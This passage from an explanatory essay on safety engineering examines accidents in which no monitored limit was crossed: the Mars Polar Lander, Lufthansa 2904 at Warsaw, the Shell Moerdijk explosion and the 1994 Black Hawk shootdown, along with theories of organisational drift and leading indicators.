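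2. When the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the program checked for faulty sensors. It ignored any sensor that was showing contact at that moment.
3. From then on, it shut down the engines if any leg with a good sensor had its flag set to "landed".

The legs were due to spring open at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In most tests, the jolt made the sensors signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds, which could be long enough to set the "landed" flag. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the sensors would again correctly show no contact and pass the fault check, but the flag would still be set because the program had no instruction to reset it. The engines would stop immediately.

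At a height of 40 m, the lander would have been falling at about 13 m/s. With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 m/s. The planned landing speed was 2.4 m/s.

A pulse set the flag if it covered two readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always did, one shorter than 10 never did, and one of T milliseconds in between had a chance of (T − 10)/10. After the loss, engineers twice opened the legs of a similar lander in a chamber that imitated Martian conditions. The pulses lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in the other. Their chances of setting a flag were therefore 20%, 100%, 0%, 60%, 20% and 100%, an average of 50%. If each leg independently had a 50% chance, at least one of the three would set its flag in 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of landings. The board, which had many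 more tests to go on, thought a false signal almost certain.

The mission's engineers had written a requirement that should have prevented this. The lander was not to use the sensor data above a certain height, at first 12 metres and later 40. But they did not explain in the requirement that its purpose was to guard against false signals, and somebody left it out of the more detailed specification given to the programmers. The JPL Special Review Board thinks that this may also be why nobody tested for it. Leveson uses the lander as an example of software that operates exactly as specified, while the board says that the programmers did not properly implement the intended behaviour. They differ mainly because the program matched the software specification but not the system requirements from which it came.

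Two precautions contributed to the problem. Engineers had the program start reading the sensors early because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on other missions. They added the fault check in case a sensor jammed in the "contact" position. When they tested the check with a jammed sensor, the program ignored that sensor and shut the engines down correctly at touchdown, which increased their confidence. Nobody tested how the program responded when a sensor signalled contact briefly and then recovered.

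Engineers had several chances to notice the problem. A test in June 1997 showed the pulses, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent when the team reviewed the program two weeks later. A year later, technicians opened the legs with the landing software running. The sensors gave no signals because of an error in the wiring diagram. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

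A test engineer discovered the error during work on the next lander. The engineer pressed the "touchdown" button too early, let go of it, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway. The programmers fixed the problem with one line that resets the flag.

The spacecraft measured the dangerous quantity, its height, and a radar reading of 40 metres allowed the engines to shut down. From there the lander would have needed another 2.3 seconds to reach the ground even in free fall, so it could not have touched down in the next hundredth of a second unless the radar was badly wrong. The software had no rule that compared the radar height with the touchdown signal. If the board's reconstruction is correct, no reading left its limits before the engines stopped and no part failed, since the pulses were normal behaviour for the touchdown sensors.

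### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people aboard were seriously injured.

An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The third means is the wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly if they deploy fully in flight. In 1991 a reverser opened in the air on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's designers therefore used interlocks to block these devices until the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident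 to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

| Device | When the aircraft's systems allowed it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing gear legs were compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main legs were compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both legs were turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated |

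(In other passages the commission says that the wheel brakes also depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, which conflicts with the last row.)

Other aircraft had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, near the runway. The pilots flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and tilted the aircraft slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left landing gear did not compress enough to register until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

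During those nine seconds the pilot tried the brakes, found they did nothing, and asked his colleague for help. The crew also set the reverser levers to full, without effect. When the left leg compressed, with 1,275 metres of runway left, the spoilers rose and the reversers began to move. The wheel brakes started to work about four seconds later. The aircraft went off the end of the runway at 72 knots.

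The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes, and the two legs together had to carry at least 21% of that before the spoilers could rise. At high speed the wings were still carrying most of the weight. The spoilers would have shifted it to the wheels quickly, but the rule required part of that shift to happen first. The alternative condition, wheel speed, would probably have solved this on a dry runway. In Warsaw there was water on the runway, and three of the four main tyres were considerably worn. The commission thinks the tyres were probably riding on the water from the start, which can keep wheels from spinning up.

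By a rough calculation, the aircraft could have stopped on the runway if all three devices had worked from the first contact, though perhaps only just. At the commission's average deceleration of 2.1 m/s², an aircraft moving at 170 knots, or 87 m/s, needs about 1,820 metres to stop, and the runway had 2,030 metres left when the right wheels touched. The recorded speeds and distances suggest a lower average of about 1.9 m/s², which would require nearly 2,000 metres.

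The commission nevertheless names the crew's decisions as the cause, and treats the aircraft's design as an influence on them. The tailwind was about 18 knots at touchdown, above the operating limit of 10, and a cockpit display showed the wind during the approach. The manual gave a landing distance of 1,964 metres with a 10-knot tailwind and 6 millimetres of water on the runway, which would have left more than 800 metres to spare. The crew could also have abandoned the landing and tried again. They touched down too fast and too far along the runway, and the interlocks then used up the remaining margin.

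The specification lacked a requirement that the braking devices be available as soon as the aircraft is on the runway, even if it lands gently or on one side first. The commission also asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, because the crew could not release the spoilers and reversers themselves.

The tailwind in this accident was above a declared limit while the crew could still have climbed away, so a threshold was crossed. But no alarm drew attention to it, and the instruments did not compare the distance needed to stop with the runway remaining, which was the comparison that mattered. The commission found the aircraft serviceable and, apart from the worn tyres, reported nothing wrong with the equipment before the crash.

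### Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical works in Moerdijk were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst in its two reactors. They had to wet the catalyst pellets with liquid ethylbenzene and warm them slowly. Everyone believed this step was harmless. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, that belief came from a 1977 test at 130 °C, in which ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst then in use.

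The catalyst had since changed. According to Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, the new one contained more metal in an oxidised, reactive form, the supplier had not explicitly reported the new formula, and nobody repeated the test. KIVI reports that Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, later told a meeting that the company's runaway-reaction experiments had left out this combination because the liquid was supposed to be inert.

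The second reactor needed about 22 tonnes of ethylbenzene an hour to keep its pellets wet. In the last hour, the flow twice fell almost to zero. According to Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced heat. Where there was enough liquid, it carried the heat away, but dry patches grew very hot. The heat started a second reaction, which released gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

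| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The operator starts circulating ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | Heating begins |
| 21:28 | The operator increases the heating because the temperature is rising too slowly |
| 22:16 | A trip closes the gas vent |
| 22:48 | A temperature alarm sounds |
| 22:48:26 | The explosions begin |

The vent led from a vessel that separated gas from liquid to a flare, where the gas burned. Liquid must not enter the flare, so a trip closed the vent whenever the liquid level in the vessel was too high. At 22:16 the trip closed the vent as designed, but this also trapped the gas from the reaction, and the pressure rose. Two vessels exploded, injuring two people and throwing debris as far as 800 metres.

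The pressure relief valves could not handle the pressure. Their designers had planned for a problem with the hydrogen feed and estimated that a runaway reaction would reach only about 74 °C and a few bar. An earlier incident at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, had exceeded that temperature by hundreds of degrees, but nobody revised the estimates.

It is less clear why the vent stayed closed. Marsh says the operator did not reset the trip when the liquid level returned to normal. Leveson reports that the trip had closed the vent once before that night and that the control system had then reset it. The second time, the trip was not reset, and the Dutch Safety Board could not establish why. Leveson recommends examining the software closely. The trip therefore followed its specification when it closed the vent, but may not have done so in keeping it closed.

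The specification lacked a requirement that gas have a way out for as long as the reactor could produce it. The plant needed another route for when liquid made the normal one unusable, or at least a rule that closing the vent also stopped the heating. That rule would have stopped the heating 32 minutes before the explosions and might have prevented them, unless the reaction was already hot enough to continue by itself.

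Moerdijk is a boundary case. The liquid level left its limits half an hour before the explosions, and the pressure left its limits later, so the accident fits the definition only if the loss was already inevitable by 22:16. But the high level indicated a risk of liquid in the flare, which the trip had dealt with, rather than a runaway reaction. The reactor's temperature was the reading most closely related to the real danger, and its alarm sounded less than half a minute before the first explosion. No instrument measured the hot spots themselves. According to Leveson, none of the physical safety equipment failed until the vessels burst.

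The operators had little help in interpreting what they saw. Marsh notes that widely varying flows and frequent alarms were normal for this kind of restart. The panel operator and the team leader had never restarted the unit after a catalyst change, which happened only every three or four years. Their training told them to stabilise, slow down or stop the process if it went outside its limits, but their instructions left out the critical limits or gave wrong ones. The control system automated normal production but left most of the heating to them. Leveson adds that features deliberately built into it made the reaction harder for them to control.

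### Interlocks as controllers

In STAMP, an interlock is a controller, and its process model may be only a single yes-or-no value. The model can be wrong, or correct but too simple, as the next table shows.

| Case | State that the rule assumed | Actual state | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reactor | The present settings are safe to keep | The reaction has just started | The computer does not increase the cooling |
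| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | At least one leg is on the ground | The lander is 40 metres up | The program stops the engines in mid-air |
| Warsaw | The aircraft may still be flying | It is on the runway | The interlocks release the spoilers and reversers too late |
| Moerdijk | Liquid could enter the flare | Gas is also building up | The trip keeps the vent closed for too long |

The last column has one example of each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

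Adding an interlock can therefore add hazards. The trip at Moerdijk was there to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also closed the vent while gas was forming. The lander's touchdown program, which was meant to stop the engines on landing, made it possible for a jolt at 1,500 metres to stop them at 40 metres. An analyst using STPA would examine an interlock's commands in the same way as a pilot's or an operator's, asking when each one would be dangerous.

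Many trips in chemical plants close the feed and open the emergency cooling. This leaves most reactors safer, so a false alarm usually wastes only time and money. The lander and the airliner had no such safe default. The lander had to stop its engines once it was on the ground, but stopping them any earlier would make it crash. The A320 needed its spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy on the runway and to stay locked in flight.

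### One sensor or all of them

The lander's program stopped the engines if any one leg signalled contact, while the A320's interlocks required both main legs to be compressed. The lander's rule made the system less likely to miss a real touchdown but more likely to register a false one, and the A320's rule did the reverse.

Suppose a vehicle has two contact sensors. Each has a 0.1% chance of falsely signalling contact before landing and a 1% chance of missing a real landing, and their errors are independent. (These figures are invented.)

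| Rule | Chance of a false landing signal | Chance of missing a real landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.0001% | 2% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes a false signal about 2,000 times less likely and a missed landing about 200 times more likely. These figures assume that sensor errors are independent, but often they are not. A single jolt can disturb all three legs of a lander, and when an aircraft touches down on one side first, the leg on the other side will lag.

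Based on the test figures above, requiring all three of the lander's legs to signal contact would have cut the chance of an early shutdown from 87.5% to 12.5%. But on uneven ground one leg might stay in the air, and the engines could keep running and tip the lander over. The engineers had chosen the one-leg rule to prevent that.

Changing the number of sensors that must agree reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires different information. The lander could have ignored any contact signal that began above 40 metres. In Warsaw, the aircraft's radio altimeter read zero from the moment the right wheels touched, apart from one reading of 2 feet. A rule that accepted one compressed leg together with a height of zero could have released the spoilers almost nine seconds sooner. It would also have made the spoilers depend on the altimeter, so the designers would have had to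 consider what would happen if the altimeter was wrong.

### Poor interlocks or a general risk?

These accidents arguably show a problem with badly designed interlocks, not with interlocks in general. Marsh lists the vent trip at Moerdijk under "inadequate design", along with the undersized relief system. The lander needed one more line of code, and the batch reactor needed a rule that took account of the stage of the process.

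The reply is right that engineers should not remove their interlocks. Investigators report on the landing in which an interlock delayed the spoilers, but nobody reports on the flights in which the same interlock prevented a dangerous deployment, so we can't tell from four accidents how often interlocks help or harm. Some accidents, such as those at Griesheim and Kuraray, also happen because there is no working interlock.

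But "poor design" is much easier to recognise after an accident. The lander's program went through well-attended reviews, and its fault check passed the test the engineers had devised. The vent trip at Moerdijk worked as a liquid-level trip should. To see what was wrong, someone had to consider a brief pulse on a parachute, or gas from a liquid that everyone thought was inert. Designers can only allow for such states if somebody has identified them, and checking each interlock against its own specification will not identify them.

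Adding an override would move the decision to a person whose process model may also be wrong. It might well have helped in Warsaw, where the pilots mistakenly thought that both sets of wheels were on the runway but were right that the aircraft needed to brake. At Moerdijk, Marsh's account implies that the operator could have reopened the vent, but amid the usual alarms he did not. In other circumstances, an override would let a crew deploy the reversers in flight, which is the accident the interlock exists to prevent.

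Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing the process, as Dulac and colleagues urged in their reply to Perrow. Shell now flushes the Moerdijk reactor with nitrogen instead of ethylbenzene, so that particular reaction cannot start during the flush, whether the vent is open or closed.

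## Organisations that became unsafe while their indicators stayed normal

An interlock applies a fixed rule, while people change how they work all the time. Most of these changes save effort or money and do no harm, but together they can bring an organisation to a point where one ordinary mistake causes a disaster. Leveson's *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) adds that this can happen without anybody deciding to take a large risk. Meanwhile, the figures managers watch, such as the number of accidents, may look as good as ever.

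Three researchers have explained this differently. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen emphasised pressure to save money and effort, while Scott Snook, a US Army officer, emphasised the gap between written rules and daily practice. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, thinks that ordinary variations in people's work can be enough to cause an accident.

### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

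*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) represents an organisation's way of working as a point in a space with three edges. Past the first the company goes bankrupt, past the second the staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third the work is no longer safe. The point moves as people try out small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers also push it away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move it towards the unsafe edge.

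Dulac and colleagues describe schedule pressure at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the launch of a space station module.

A company soon notices when it is short of money or its staff are overworked. Growing danger is harder to notice, because hazardous systems usually have several defences and nothing visible happens when one lapses. Suppose workers at a plant make ten dangerous slips a year, and two independent checks each catch 99% of them. A slip will get past both and cause an accident about once in 1,000 years. If one check lapses, this will happen about once in ten years. But the plant still has a 74% chance of going three years without an accident, so its record will probably look the same as before.

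Nobody can judge whether a shortcut is safe without knowing which other defences still work, and the people who know that may be in another department or company. Rasmussen's example is the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died.

Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in six areas of work, including harbour design, cargo and scheduling. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and required a different docking procedure. The crew pumped water into tanks at the bow so the ramp could reach the upper car deck, and this left the bow low. Managers also wanted prompt departures. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no instrument showing their position.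 He assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep.

Most of the planning decisions made sense to the people who made them. The managers' refusal to fit a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed is harder to defend, because captains had asked for one and a sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

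In 1991 the United States and its allies set up a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. One task force commander led the operation. Under him, an air force headquarters ran the fighters, and an army centre ran the Black Hawk helicopters that carried people and supplies. The air force headquarters also had some authority over the helicopters.

A large radar aircraft called an AWACS tracked everyone in the air. One controller aboard handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and a senior director supervised both. The AWACS also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who represented the air force headquarters and could stop an attack.

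On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks with 26 people aboard entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at the town of Zakhu. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. Mountains then blocked their signals. The AWACS computer kept moving their track across the screen at its last known speed and direction, but the letter H that identified it as a helicopter disappeared.

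Two F-15 fighters entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters, to search it for hostile aircraft. Two minutes later the lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact on radar. He queried it with an electronic identification system, which sends a coded signal and waits for an automatic reply from any friendly aircraft. He got no reply in one mode, and in another he saw a friendly symbol for about a second, then nothing for four or five seconds. When he reported the contact to the AWACS, a controller told him there was nothing on the radar at that position. When he reported it again, a controller confirmed a contact there but did not mention friendly helicopters.

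Each F-15 then flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot told investigators from the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, that he looked at them for three or four seconds (*Operation Provide Comfort*, 1997). He took them for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq used, and asked the other pilot to confirm. The other pilot answered "tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot understood this as agreement. Each F-15 fired one missile, and everyone aboard the helicopters died.

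### What each person believed

Leveson, Allen and Storey apply STAMP to the shootdown in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The table summarises the process models they describe.

| Who | What they controlled | What they believed | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk pilots | The helicopters | Their identification code and radio frequency were right | The zone had its own code and frequency |
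| F-15 pilots | The missiles | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Two were, with permission to enter before the fighters |
| Controller for aircraft in transit | Tracking of the helicopters | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | They were deep inside it |
| Controller for the zone | Aircraft inside the zone | No helicopters needed attention | A colleague had kept the helicopters under his own control |
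| Senior director | The two controllers | The helicopters had landed | They were flying |
| Airborne Command Element | Permission to attack | The pilots would ask him before firing | They fired without asking |
| Task force commander | The whole operation | All fighter pilots received the helicopters' schedules | The F-16 pilots did, but the F-15 pilots did not |

Many of these beliefs had a sensible origin. The commander flew with the F-16 squadron and had seen the helicopters' schedules at its briefings, so he had reason to think the F-15 pilots saw them too. He did not know that the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron's leader had never asked for them because F-15s did not fly that low.

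The helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone, and only for a short time, so AWACS crews left them with the transit controller to avoid handing them over twice. On the day of the shootdown, the helicopter pilots gave their destination by its code name, "Lima". The controller did not know which town that was and did not look it up. After the accident he found the list of code names at the back of the AWACS aircraft.

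The F-15 pilots had learned to recognise Black Hawks from photographs taken on the ground, and none showed the extra fuel tanks that made these two look like Hinds.

A radio precaution failed because only half of it was in place. The Black Hawk helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and the commander had heard that they stayed on the transit frequency for safety. But to talk to them, the F-15 pilots would also have had to switch off their anti-jamming mode. The pilots' orders listed several types of aircraft that required this, and Black Hawks were not among them.

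### Why no alarm sounded

The safety constraint was that nobody should fire at a friendly aircraft. To meet it, the F-15 pilots had to know who else was in the zone, but nobody had told them about the helicopters.

GAO reports that friendly signals from the helicopters appeared on the AWACS screens on and off from about seven minutes before the shootdown, then continuously for two minutes. But no alarm compared the helicopters' position with the one the F-15 pilots had reported. For the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. Earlier, the surveillance officer had noticed the loose H symbol and sent an arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

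The nearest thing to a safety instrument was the electronic identification system, but a missing reply could mean either a hostile aircraft or a friendly one behind a mountain. The official accident board blamed one of the missing replies on the helicopters' wrong code. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters used. Nobody has explained why they did not. Leveson and colleagues therefore say that all the equipment worked as intended except, perhaps, this system.

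The shootdown is only loosely an accident in which no limit was crossed, because whether an aircraft is friendly is not a quantity that can have a limit. It resembles such accidents because people fired after making the checks they thought were enough, and nothing on board any of the aircraft warned them to stop.

### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the shootdown to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A headquarters writes rules to coordinate its units. On most days the units hardly interact, and following every rule is a nuisance, so each unit adapts the rules to its own job while still expecting the others to follow them as written. These differences become dangerous only when the units depend on one another, as they did when the helicopters flew further into the zone and stayed longer than usual.

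Leveson and colleagues also describe practice moving away from procedure, but they question Snook's explanation for the missing handover. He blames a broken computer terminal that forced the two controllers to sit apart. They reply that crews did not hand helicopters over even when the controllers sat side by side.

Snook concludes that everyone behaved as theory would predict, and he calls the shootdown a normal accident, using Perrow's term. GAO's evidence about the F-15 pilots makes this hard to accept in full. The rules required pilots to tell the Airborne Command Element about any unidentified aircraft they intercepted, but the two pilots on 14 April did not contact him. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored his order to break off an interception, and the headquarters had then reminded their unit that his word was final.

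The pilots also had plenty of time. One officer told GAO that they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone. The task force commander thought they hurried partly because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and might have taken the credit. Practical drift explains the pilots' wrong picture of the zone better than it explains their haste. GAO adds that it is difficult to say whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome.

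### Functional resonance

Hollnagel's theory of functional resonance doesn't require any long-term change, unlike practical drift, in which practice has moved away from the rules. People constantly adjust their work to the time and information they have, so they finish a task a little early or late, or do it more or less precisely. These adjustments usually cancel out or don't matter, but occasionally several reinforce one another, and their combined effect is much larger than that of any one of them. Hollnagel stresses that the same adjustments make the work succeed on other days.

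If a helicopter's position report passes through three people, each of whom normally takes between one and four minutes to handle it, the report can take up to twelve minutes to arrive. Fighters will arrive ten minutes after it is sent. If every delay in the normal range is equally likely and the three delays are independent, the report will arrive too late about 5% of the time. If the three delays are always equal, because a busy morning slows everyone by the same amount, it will be late about 22% of the time. In both cases, everyone stays within their normal range. As with separate limits on speed and distance, each value can be acceptable while the combination is dangerous.

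Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, is a way of looking for such combinations. Analysts list the activities in a system, describe how each normally varies, work out how the variations could combine, and then propose ways to monitor or dampen them. They describe each activity by six features. For the F-15 pilots' task of identifying an unknown aircraft, these could be:

- **Input:** a radar contact.
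- **Output:** a decision that the aircraft is friendly or hostile.
- **Precondition:** the pilots know which friendly aircraft are in the zone.
- **Resources:** the identification system and a book of aircraft pictures.
- **Control:** the rules about when pilots may fire.
- **Time:** the F-16s are due in 10 to 15 minutes.

The precondition depends on another activity, writing the daily flight schedule. GAO reports that the schedule listed "as required" instead of specific flying times for the helicopters, because their missions changed from day to day. Such vague entries were normal and usually harmless. An analyst who had linked the two activities could have asked what the pilots would do if they met a helicopter they did not expect from the schedule.

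Investigators would look for different things under each of the three theories. An investigator using Rasmussen's would look for pressure and ask whether safety margins had shrunk. There was some evidence of this in 1994. AWACS crews were working at a faster pace than ever while defence budgets fell, and this crew had completed only one of its two required simulator sessions. An investigator using Snook's would compare the rules with what people did, especially where the work involved units that rarely met. Hollnagel's theory could apply even to an organisation that had followed its rules and changed nothing for years.

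### Choosing the wrong indicator

Before the shootdown, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident. That record is only limited evidence of safety. If the daily risk had been constant, 1,000 days without an accident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a daily risk above about 0.3%, or one accident every 11 months on average. If the risk had been rising, the earlier days would be even less useful for estimating the risk on later ones.

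Although the accident count stayed normal, other indicators were worse. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. In early 1994, the air force headquarters held a safety meeting about a series of incidents, including near-collisions in the air. The task force commander asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff, but a superior refused.

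The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the best-known case of managers relying on the wrong indicator. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation tower, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. The refinery's injury rate for 2004 had been the lowest in its history, but internal audits and reviews in the years before the explosion had reported equipment in poor condition, overdue safety work and weak training. A survey early in 2005 found that many workers feared a catastrophe.

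Injury rates mostly count minor accidents such as falls and cuts. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and an explosion once in 50 years. If explosions become five times as likely, the expected number of events a year rises from 20.02 to 20.1. Chance alone would typically change the number of minor injuries by four or five from year to year, which would hide the increase. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were protected against explosions and large releases.

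At Texas City, the tower's level gauge showed the level falling while the tower was filling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Because these instruments failed, the case is not an example of an accident in which every part worked, but it is still evidence about the choice of indicators.

### Watching the assumptions

Rasmussen considers several ways to stop an organisation from drifting. A wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He thinks it more promising to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* therefore calls for a clearer statement of the conditions that safe operation depends on, and for visible indicators of its boundaries.

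In 2015 Leveson proposed assumption-based leading indicators, which are signs that an assumption behind a system's design is false or becoming weaker. Every design relies on such assumptions, for example that operators will have certain training or that a valve will get regular maintenance. The engineers write the assumptions down, decide how to check each one, and name the person who will act if it fails. An assumption may have been wrong from the start, it may have been right on paper while the people who built or ran the system did something else, or it may have been true until the system or its surroundings changed.

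She distinguishes between actions that keep an assumption true, such as a lock that prevents people from bypassing a procedure, and actions that limit the harm if the assumption fails. The engineers also set signposts for changes they can foresee. A signpost is an event that requires a new safety analysis, such as a new route or a different catalyst.

The next table applies the idea to the no-fly zone. The checks are invented.

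| Assumption | Possible check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Every fighter squadron gets the helicopters' schedule | Ask each squadron for today's copy | The F-15 squadron did not have one |
| Aircraft inside the zone use the zone's code | Compare the codes on the AWACS screens once a week | Black Hawks routinely used the wrong one |
| Helicopters stay near the edge of the zone | Treat any longer flight as a signpost | The flight to Irbil needed special arrangements |
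| Fighter pilots can recognise Black Hawks from the air | Test them with photographs taken from above | The pilots' training had probably not been good enough |

None of these checks needs a new sensor, and a clerk could do the first one by telephone. They would also have worked without a prior accident or near miss. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes a 1993 statement by the Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, that peacekeeping flights did not need special training programmes because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". Someone could have written down that assumption and tested it.

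These four assumptions were chosen with hindsight. A large system has thousands, and nobody can check them all every week. Leveson suggests finding them through hazard analysis and prioritising those whose failure could do the most harm over those that seem most likely to fail, because people are poor judges of the likelihood of rare events. Leveson and Thomas include leading indicators among the uses of STPA. Like a sensor or an interlock, the method can't help with something nobody has noticed.

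### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

In the blog post *Fallibility Realised is Not Drift into Failure*, Long (2025) criticises the theory that organisations drift into failure. He complains that people treat a quiet period as success and then, once something goes wrong, decide that the organisation had been drifting all along. He argues that a paper about the 2010 Pike River mine disaster in New Zealand fits the events to the theory.

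*Drifting into failure* (2014) describes the risk before an accident as gradually increasing but essentially unrecognised, which means nobody measured it at the time. In some cases, though, people left written evidence beforehand. The auditors at Texas City reported before the explosion, and the helicopter pilots complained about the fighters six months before the shootdown.

But such evidence is a useful warning only if it is rarer in organisations that do not go on to have an accident. Rasmussen says that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by doing so. Suppose 1% of plants have a major accident in a given decade, and auditors find serious departures from procedure at 90% of those plants and 60% of the others. A plant where auditors find such departures then has a 1.5% chance of an accident that decade, compared with 1% for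 the average plant. An investigator who studied only the plants that had accidents would find departures at almost all of them and might greatly overestimate their value as a warning.

### Could these theories explain anything?

A believer in drift can say that an organisation crossed the boundary if it has an accident, and that it has been lucky so far if it doesn't. Baron, an aviation safety consultant, writes that organisations drift back over time even after an accident has made them correct their practices. After the shootdown, the US military took hundreds of corrective actions. One team inspected the operation in 1994 and made more than 40 recommendations, and another inspected it in October 1995 and made 166 more. Without a measure of drift chosen in advance, the second set of recommendations could mean that people had begun to drift again, or only that the second team was more thorough.

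Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, defends the idea of drift but concedes that existing models make drift hard to predict. Rasmussen's later accident diagrams connect events on the ground with decisions by companies and governments, but Leveson says the choice of which factors to include is still arbitrary. Her own analysis of the shootdown is open to a similar objection, since one official counted more than 130 mistakes and any short account has to leave most of them out.

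The theories make some testable predictions. If Rasmussen is right, safety margins should shrink faster at plants under growing financial pressure. Researchers could choose a few measures in advance, such as overdue inspections and the number of staff on each shift, and track them at many plants for years. His theory would be weakened if margins shrank no faster at the plants under pressure, or if accidents were no more common where margins had shrunk. He also claims that if a safety measure had removed an accident's immediate trigger, another would very likely have set it off later. If so, plants that fix only the trigger of a near miss should go on to have about as many accidents as plants that fix nothing.

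Snook's theory predicts that practice will differ most from the written rules among groups that seldom work together, and that accidents will cluster when those groups have to do so. The theory would be weakened if auditors found equally wide gaps among groups that cooperate every day, or if groups that followed the written rules had just as many accidents when they worked together. Leveson cites incidents in the steel industry, most of which happened where people's areas of work overlapped. These fit Snook's prediction but do not show that anyone's practice had drifted from the written rules.

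To test functional resonance, researchers would need to record each activity's normal variation before any accident happens. If most accidents then turned out to involve at least one activity far outside its usual range, ordinary variation would not explain them. For the shootdown, it would help to know how long F-15 pilots usually spent looking at an unknown aircraft. The lead pilot's pass of three or four seconds was ordinary variation if that was typical, but an unusual mistake if most pilots took much longer.

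## How common these accidents are and whether analysis finds them in advance

Nobody appears to have counted accidents without a threshold crossing. A researcher would need to know what the instruments showed in each accident and when the loss became inevitable, and official statistics usually record neither. For example, companies in the United States must report serious chemical releases to the CSB, and they filed 609 reports between March 2020 and February 2026, according to Safety+Health's *'Safety can't depend on a badge color'*. Of these, 334 involved serious injuries and 92 involved deaths, but the figures don't show how many releases came without a warning.

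The nearest substitutes are studies of what caused accidents, or of errors that could have caused them.

### Counts of causes

Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) examines the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Testers found 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common source was the requirements. Because testers found all 209 before the software went into use, the study cannot show how many dangerous errors testing misses. Some do get through testing. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

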